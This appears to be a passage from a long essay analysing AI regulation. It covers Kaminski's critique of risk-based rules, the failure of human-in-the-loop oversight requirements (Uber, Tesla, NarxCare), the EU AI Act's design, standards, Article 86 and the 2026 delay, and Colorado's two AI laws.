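The models can conflict, because employees may write less candidly about a system's faults if they know the public will read the assessment. The Algorithmic Accountability Act offered a compromise in which companies could keep their full assessments private while the Federal Trade Commission published an annual report and a database of extracts. Kaminski doubted that companies would reduce risks on the public's behalf if nobody outside the company could check.

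She also thought lawmakers were using too few tools. The 2022 abstract of her article lists conditional licensing, liability and design mandates among the tools they had overlooked. A conditional licence might let a hospital use the algorithm only for a stated purpose and with trained staff, and a regulator could revoke it if harms appeared. A design mandate could require a way to shut the system down. Liability could give a patient the algorithm overlooked a claim for damages. In the Lawfare paper, Kaminski added public standards for performance, tests against worst-case scenarios and bans on "snake oil" systems, such as hiring software that claims to read an applicant's personality. She offered these as options and did not work out what a licensing agency would cost or which systems should need its approval.

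### Humans in the loop

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions often require a human in the loop. The health-care algorithm had one, since doctors decided whom to enrol, but the software did not prompt them to consider the patients it had missed.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that in the United States alone, more than forty government policies required some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. The three law professors disagreed about how far to trust machines. Price expected medical AI to do tremendous good, while Crootof had warned that autonomous weapons would make horrific mistakes. But they agreed that most rules on human oversight set people up to fail.

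They called the usual error the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are good at repetitive work and people are good at judging unusual situations, so a regulator assumes that putting them together will combine their strengths. However, the combination creates new problems. A person may have too little training or come to trust a machine that is usually right. The screen may leave out something important, or control may pass to the person too late.

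A self-driving car can hand control to its driver too late for the driver to do much. US safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash. Even such a late handoff makes it easier to blame the driver.

Kaminski describes a similar problem in the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car alerted its backup driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one and disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's tests, that braking would have prevented the crash seventeen times out of twenty. Prosecutors charged the driver, who had apparently been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's conduct, but the National Transportation Safety Board looked at the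 whole system and also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

Crootof and colleagues therefore wanted lawmakers to say what the person is there to do. They listed nine roles. A person may correct errors or bias, keep a failing system from doing damage, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. A person may also stand in for human values, slow a process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear (the "warm body" role), or help others use the system. These roles can conflict. For example, someone told to slow decisions down will find it hard to correct errors quickly.

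NarxCare, software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids, shows how a doctor can have the final say and still have little freedom to use it. The company Appriss built it to search state prescription databases for warning signs, such as visits to several pharmacies. At least eight states also used its Overdose Risk Score, which drew on health and criminal justice records. One study found that such screening often wrongly flagged cancer patients as "doctor shoppers" because they had to see several specialists. Critics also warned that counting depression and trauma as risk factors could disadvantage women, and that using criminal records could disadvantage people of colour.

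Appriss said that doctors and pharmacists made the final decision. But, as Kaminski points out, most states required them to consult the databases or screening tools, and they risked losing their licences if they didn't. Law enforcement also used the databases to look for doctors who prescribed too much. A doctor who trusted a patient over a high score could be risking her career. A patient in severe pain might leave without medicine, even though a trained professional had reviewed the case.

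Kaminski and her co-authors advised regulating the whole human-machine system. They looked to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators use research on how people work with machines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has 563 pages of guidelines on matters such as screens, alarms and workstations. The draft AI Act, by comparison, required developers to make human overseers aware of their tendency to defer to machines, but gave no guidance on how. Kaminski and her co-authors also noted that the overseers' need for training and authority appeared only in the draft's preamble.

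Colorado's 2022 law on government use of facial recognition required reviewers to have both training and authority. The example of NarxCare, which uses prescription databases to score patients' risk, suggests that this may not be enough, because doctors have both but also have reason to fear using their authority. Reform would have to change doctors' incentives. States could limit police use of the databases, protect doctors who prescribe in good faith, and demand evidence that the score works.

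NarxCare also adds to the practical objections to a right to contest, because the employee who reviews a complaint may be as afraid as a doctor to overrule the software. The Social Science Research Council cites writers who were blunter about human oversight in 2026, calling it "procedural theater" and a "comforting distraction".

### Catastrophic risk, rights and liability

Some dangers are too large for individual rights to handle. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) discuss regulating AI as a technology, beyond its particular applications. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) focuses on rare events that do enormous damage. Kolt argues that leading AI companies are under pressure to outpace their competitors whatever the consequences for society, and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. If an AI system contributed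 to a disaster that killed thousands, a right to an explanation would come too late, and the company might be unable to pay for the damage.

Kaminski concedes that risk regulation is "arguably well suited" to preventing catastrophes. She adds that nobody can identify or measure every such risk beforehand, especially in complex systems, where most failures are small and a few are huge. In the Lawfare paper's nuclear example, regulators assumed that buried solid waste would stay in place, although they knew they could not be sure. The rock turned out to have cracks that let water through, and plutonium can travel in water.

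The objection from catastrophe shows that individual rights cannot be the main protection against every AI harm, but it is a weaker objection to the rest of Kaminski's critique. If competition discourages companies from being careful, as Kolt argues, self-assessment is a weak safeguard. Licences, shutdown thresholds and worst-case tests would be stronger, and Kaminski complained that AI law was neglecting them.

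Alessandro Mantelero, a scholar of data protection and human rights law, disagrees with Kaminski and argues that risk regulation can and should protect rights, through impact assessments designed for the purpose. Kaminski replies that harms that are hard to measure pose similar difficulties for human rights assessments. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because she acknowledges elsewhere that risk regulation can rely on qualitative judgment. A hospital, for example, could use judgment rather than a score to assess whether its software treats patients with respect.

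Martin Kretschmer and colleagues, writing about the draft AI Act in 2023, wanted liability to be the key regulatory mechanism. Liability would give companies a financial reason to know what data they had used and how to correct a system that broke the law. It could also compensate the overlooked patient, but only if she could overcome the problems of proof that drew lawmakers to risk regulation. Lawmakers could help her by requiring the company to show that its software had not caused the harm.

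## The EU AI Act and Colorado's two AI laws, 2024 to 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with most of the design that Kaminski had criticised in the draft. She and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explain the final law in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025). The Act's first article aims to promote the "uptake" of AI as well as protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and its uniform rules are meant to let AI systems circulate across the EU. Kaminski and Selbst think Americans are still likely to mistake the Act for typical European caution.

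### Hiring software as a product

Kaminski and Selbst compare the Act's three risk tiers to a traffic light. The red tier is a short list of bans, including social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or school, and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. They trace almost all of these bans to particular news stories and call the one on predicting who will commit a crime the "Minority Report ban". Some of the bans are narrow. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to find victims, stop imminent threats or locate people suspected of serious crimes, usually with prior approval from a judge or independent authority. This ban does not cover identifying protesters later from recorded footage.

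Most of the Act concerns the yellow tier, which covers high-risk systems. This tier includes AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and AI used in eight listed areas, including hiring, credit and border control. The green tier covers everything else, and there the Act mostly encourages voluntary codes.

Software that ranks job applicants is in the yellow tier. The company that develops it, which the Act calls the provider, must reduce the software's risks to an "acceptable" level, test it, keep records and use representative training data. It would be hard to defend ten years of mostly male résumés as representative. The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, must monitor the software and tell applicants that it is using it. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement that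 appeared only in the preamble of the draft. But the provider still decides how much human oversight the system needs, and the employer follows the provider's instructions.

This arrangement comes from the EU's rules for toys and lifts. Before selling a product, the maker completes a conformity assessment showing that the product meets the law's requirements, then attaches the CE mark. The Act, like its draft, often requires an outside inspection for AI in products such as medical devices, but lets providers of hiring or credit software certify themselves. Providers of permitted biometric systems can also certify themselves if they follow published standards. Kaminski and Selbst were in some ways more surprised that self-certification also applies to AI in critical infrastructure.

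A provider can declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider must document and register this judgment, but nobody has to approve it first. Companies therefore have a reason to add a person to the process for show. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so most software for ranking applicants should remain high-risk.

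Product regulators, called market surveillance authorities, do most of the enforcement. They can demand documents and training data, order a recall and impose fines, which reach €35 million or 7 percent of annual revenue for breaking a ban. Countries can choose which agency does this. Finland proposed its transport and communications agency as the main point of contact, Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, and Luxembourg and Malta turned to their data protection authorities. Officials experienced in product safety may know little about discrimination or privacy.

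A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, but the Act gives her no right to sue either the authority or the provider. Kaminski and Selbst think this will make it harder for cases about fundamental rights to reach the Court of Justice, which has used individual complaints under the GDPR to enforce those rights.

The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so Kaminski's earlier objection about harms that are hard to measure applies to it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, reply that measuring risk and protecting rights can be compatible. In their reading, legislators first weigh the possible harm to rights against a system's purpose, which is why the ban on reading workers' emotions has an exception for medical and safety uses. Legislators then ask what regulation would cost and how much risk it would remove.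 This is a fair defence of how legislators drew the tiers. But Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who control the calculation make their systems look less risky, and the Act leaves much of the calculation to providers.

### The legal exoskeleton

Much of the yellow tier depends on terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data. The Act leaves the details to private standards organisations. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee at the European Commission's request. A company that follows a finished standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Most companies want certainty, so Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the law in practice. They call the Act a legal exoskeleton because its binding rules and large fines surround a soft interior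 that others will fill in.

A standard for the hiring software might set a maximum difference between the error rates for women and men, or it might only repeat that the data should be representative. A maximum would give an inspector something to check, but a committee of technical experts would have decided how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Without one, the provider would make that decision. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two scholars of technology law, wrote that using technical standards to govern fundamental rights puts a "constitutional bomb" under the EU's product safety system.

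The standards also give foreign governments and companies a way to influence how the EU regulates AI. World trade rules push the EU to build on international standards where they exist. NIST has tried to shape standards abroad since publishing its risk framework, while China has become more active in the international standards bodies. The EU passed the first general AI law, but others published standards before it did. Kaminski and Selbst conclude that the EU is as likely to import American and Chinese values through standards as to export its own. The Commission seems to have recognized this risk, since it reportedly excluded a third European standards body from the work for fear of American and Chinese influence.

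The Guide acknowledges that there are safeguards. European standards bodies work under more public control than American ones, and the Act calls for balanced participation. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that standards requested under EU law are part of that law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission can also reject a standard that does not adequately address fundamental rights and write "common specifications" in its place.

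The Commission's power to reject standards is the best answer to the exoskeleton argument, because it lets a public body replace what private organisations have written. But the Commission has to be willing to use that power. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Commission is not a human rights body, and that the Court of Justice has twice struck down its arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

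### General-purpose AI

The European Commission wrote the first draft of the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The draft assigned risk by intended purpose, which is hard to do for a model that can write poems, screen résumés and produce code. Legislators therefore added separate rules for what they called general-purpose AI models.

Providers of these models must keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. It doesn't require a conformity assessment for the models, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them directly. The testing duties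 are closer than the rest of the Act to the worst-case tests Kaminski recommended in 2023.

The details are again in another document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Experts drafted it with more than a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society, but the companies that make the models had privileged access to the latest text. Following the Code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, at least until a formal standard exists. Kaminski and Selbst suspect that providers may be able to keep choosing the Code even after that, which would reward them for lobbying to make it weaker than the standard. Several American companies said they would not sign, but the Commission approved the Code in August 2025 anyway. The episode is evidence that the people filling in the Act's details came under heavy pressure, and that the Commission resisted some of it.

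### Rights and compensation in other EU laws

Eike Graef and Paul Nemitz argue that critics should not judge the Act in isolation, because EU legislators designed it to complement other laws. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the product safety approach. The GDPR still gives the rejected applicant rights over her data and over some automated decisions, and lets her claim compensation if a breach harms her. Bans on discrimination also apply. The Act and these other laws together protect her better than the Act would alone, but she has to work out which law covers which part of her complaint.

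The EU has had a product liability directive since 1985, so the Guide goes too far on compensation when it says that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to back up the Act. The Guide cites the Commission's February 2025 withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. But a revised version of the product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Under the revised directive, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

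The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. A European patient who became sicker because defective software overlooked her might have a claim. The job applicant probably would not, because the directive's preamble says that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability. Kaminski and Selbst are therefore wrong about liability in general, but much closer to right about the harms for which the Act allows self-certification.

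### Article 86

The Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission was confident that testing, risk management and human oversight would help protect fundamental rights by reducing mistaken and biased decisions. The EU's data protection regulators objected that the draft overlooked the people affected by AI, and legislators added a right to an explanation in Article 86.

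Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list, excluding critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can create exceptions, and Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the right.

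Kaminski and Malgieri (2026), in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act*, describe a "hydraulic effect" between Article 86 and other laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so the more broadly courts read the GDPR's right, the less Article 86 has left to cover. Radtke concludes that the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling left Article 86 less room, though it may still help people learn how several AI systems interacted in a decision.

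Radtke sees no significant difference in scope between the two rights, because almost every AI decision about a person uses personal data. However, the GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 86 has no such limit. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan after considering the borrower's credit score and other papers. If the score did not largely determine the decision, the GDPR's right may not apply, but Article 86 could. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two provisions in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, likewise finds that Article 86 adds protection.

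The explanation may still tell the person little. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, Simona Demková of Leiden University criticises legislators for placing the duty to explain only on deployers, who may not understand the software. Her example is an officer who uses ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visa-exempt travellers. The officer could say that a search led to the refusal and that someone checked the result by hand. The traveller would not learn whether the system had used discriminatory profiling, and the officer might not know either. Demková wants deployers to consult the provider before they answer. Even a full answer would not let the traveller challenge the decision under the Act, because Article 86 contains no right to contest.

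### The delay

The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules. The first substantive amendment to the Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. Legislators had fast-tracked the amendment to meet that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates below come from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

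| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Duties to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot began on August 2, 2026, as planned. When it proposed the amendment, the European Commission warned that problems including the lack of finished standards for high-risk systems could jeopardise the Act's start. The missing standards support part of the exoskeleton argument, since companies had little to follow until the standards bodies finished their work. Kaminski and Selbst had also warned that the EU might weaken the Act by amending it. So far, the EU has mostly postponed the high-risk duties,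 and it added two bans at the same time.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, and its original start date was August 2, 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the delayed sections. A borrower who asks for an explanation before December 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR. Legislators are still negotiating the Omnibus package's proposals to amend the GDPR. If they narrowed the GDPR's right to an explanation, people would need Article 86 more.

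### Colorado's first law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in the same month that EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. In a footnote, Kaminski and Selbst note that Colorado technically acted first, but they call its law "primarily an antidiscrimination law", narrower than the EU's. Kaminski has been a member of the state's AI task force, but her membership does not show which parts of the law she supported.

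Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe Senate Bill 24-205 as the first American law to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. The law treated a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision in areas such as work, housing, credit, insurance or health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers generally also had to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments.

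The law also gave people rights. For example, an employer using hiring software would have had to tell applicants about it and give rejected applicants the reasons. Those applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, with human review where technically feasible. But they could not have sued under the law, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

The law fits Kaminski's framework of binary governance fairly well, though applying the framework here is an inference. An assessment might have found that the software marked down women across thousands of résumés, while the appeal gave one woman a chance to be heard. The law also pointed companies to NIST's voluntary framework as a model for their risk programmes, and following it could help them defend themselves against the attorney general.

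The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced it, criticised its "unintended and problematic consequences" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). He recommended a delay if the problems could not be fixed, and legislators later moved the date to June 30, 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order that singled out Colorado's law and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, and the federal government intervened in the case.

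Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* reports that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the law, blamed its defeat on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying. But Rodriguez was describing the defeat of his own law, and Weiser's testimony shows that it had also worried the official responsible for implementing it.

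### Colorado's second law

Senate Bill 26-189, signed on May 14, 2026, replaces the first law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments but keeps notice, explanation, correction and human review.

| | Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) | Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
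| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice and explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Correction and human review | Yes | Yes |

By the same inference, Colorado kept the individual half of binary governance and dropped the system-wide half. This is the opposite of the American proposals that Kaminski and Urban criticised in 2021 for favouring audits and assessments over a right to contest. It also contrasts with the EU AI Act, which gives companies many duties and the people affected few rights.

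In Colorado, the borrower would be in much the same position as under the GDPR. He could get the mistaken default corrected and have a person review the decision, but the new law does not require the bank to check how its postcode rule affects his neighbours.

An applicant whose résumé contains the word "women's" may be worse off than one whose data contains an error, because she has nothing to correct. A human reviewer who sees only her résumé may agree with the software or trust its low score, as *Humans in the Loop* warned. She can still sue for discrimination under other laws, but she would have to find the pattern herself, whereas the 2024 law would have required the employer to look for it.
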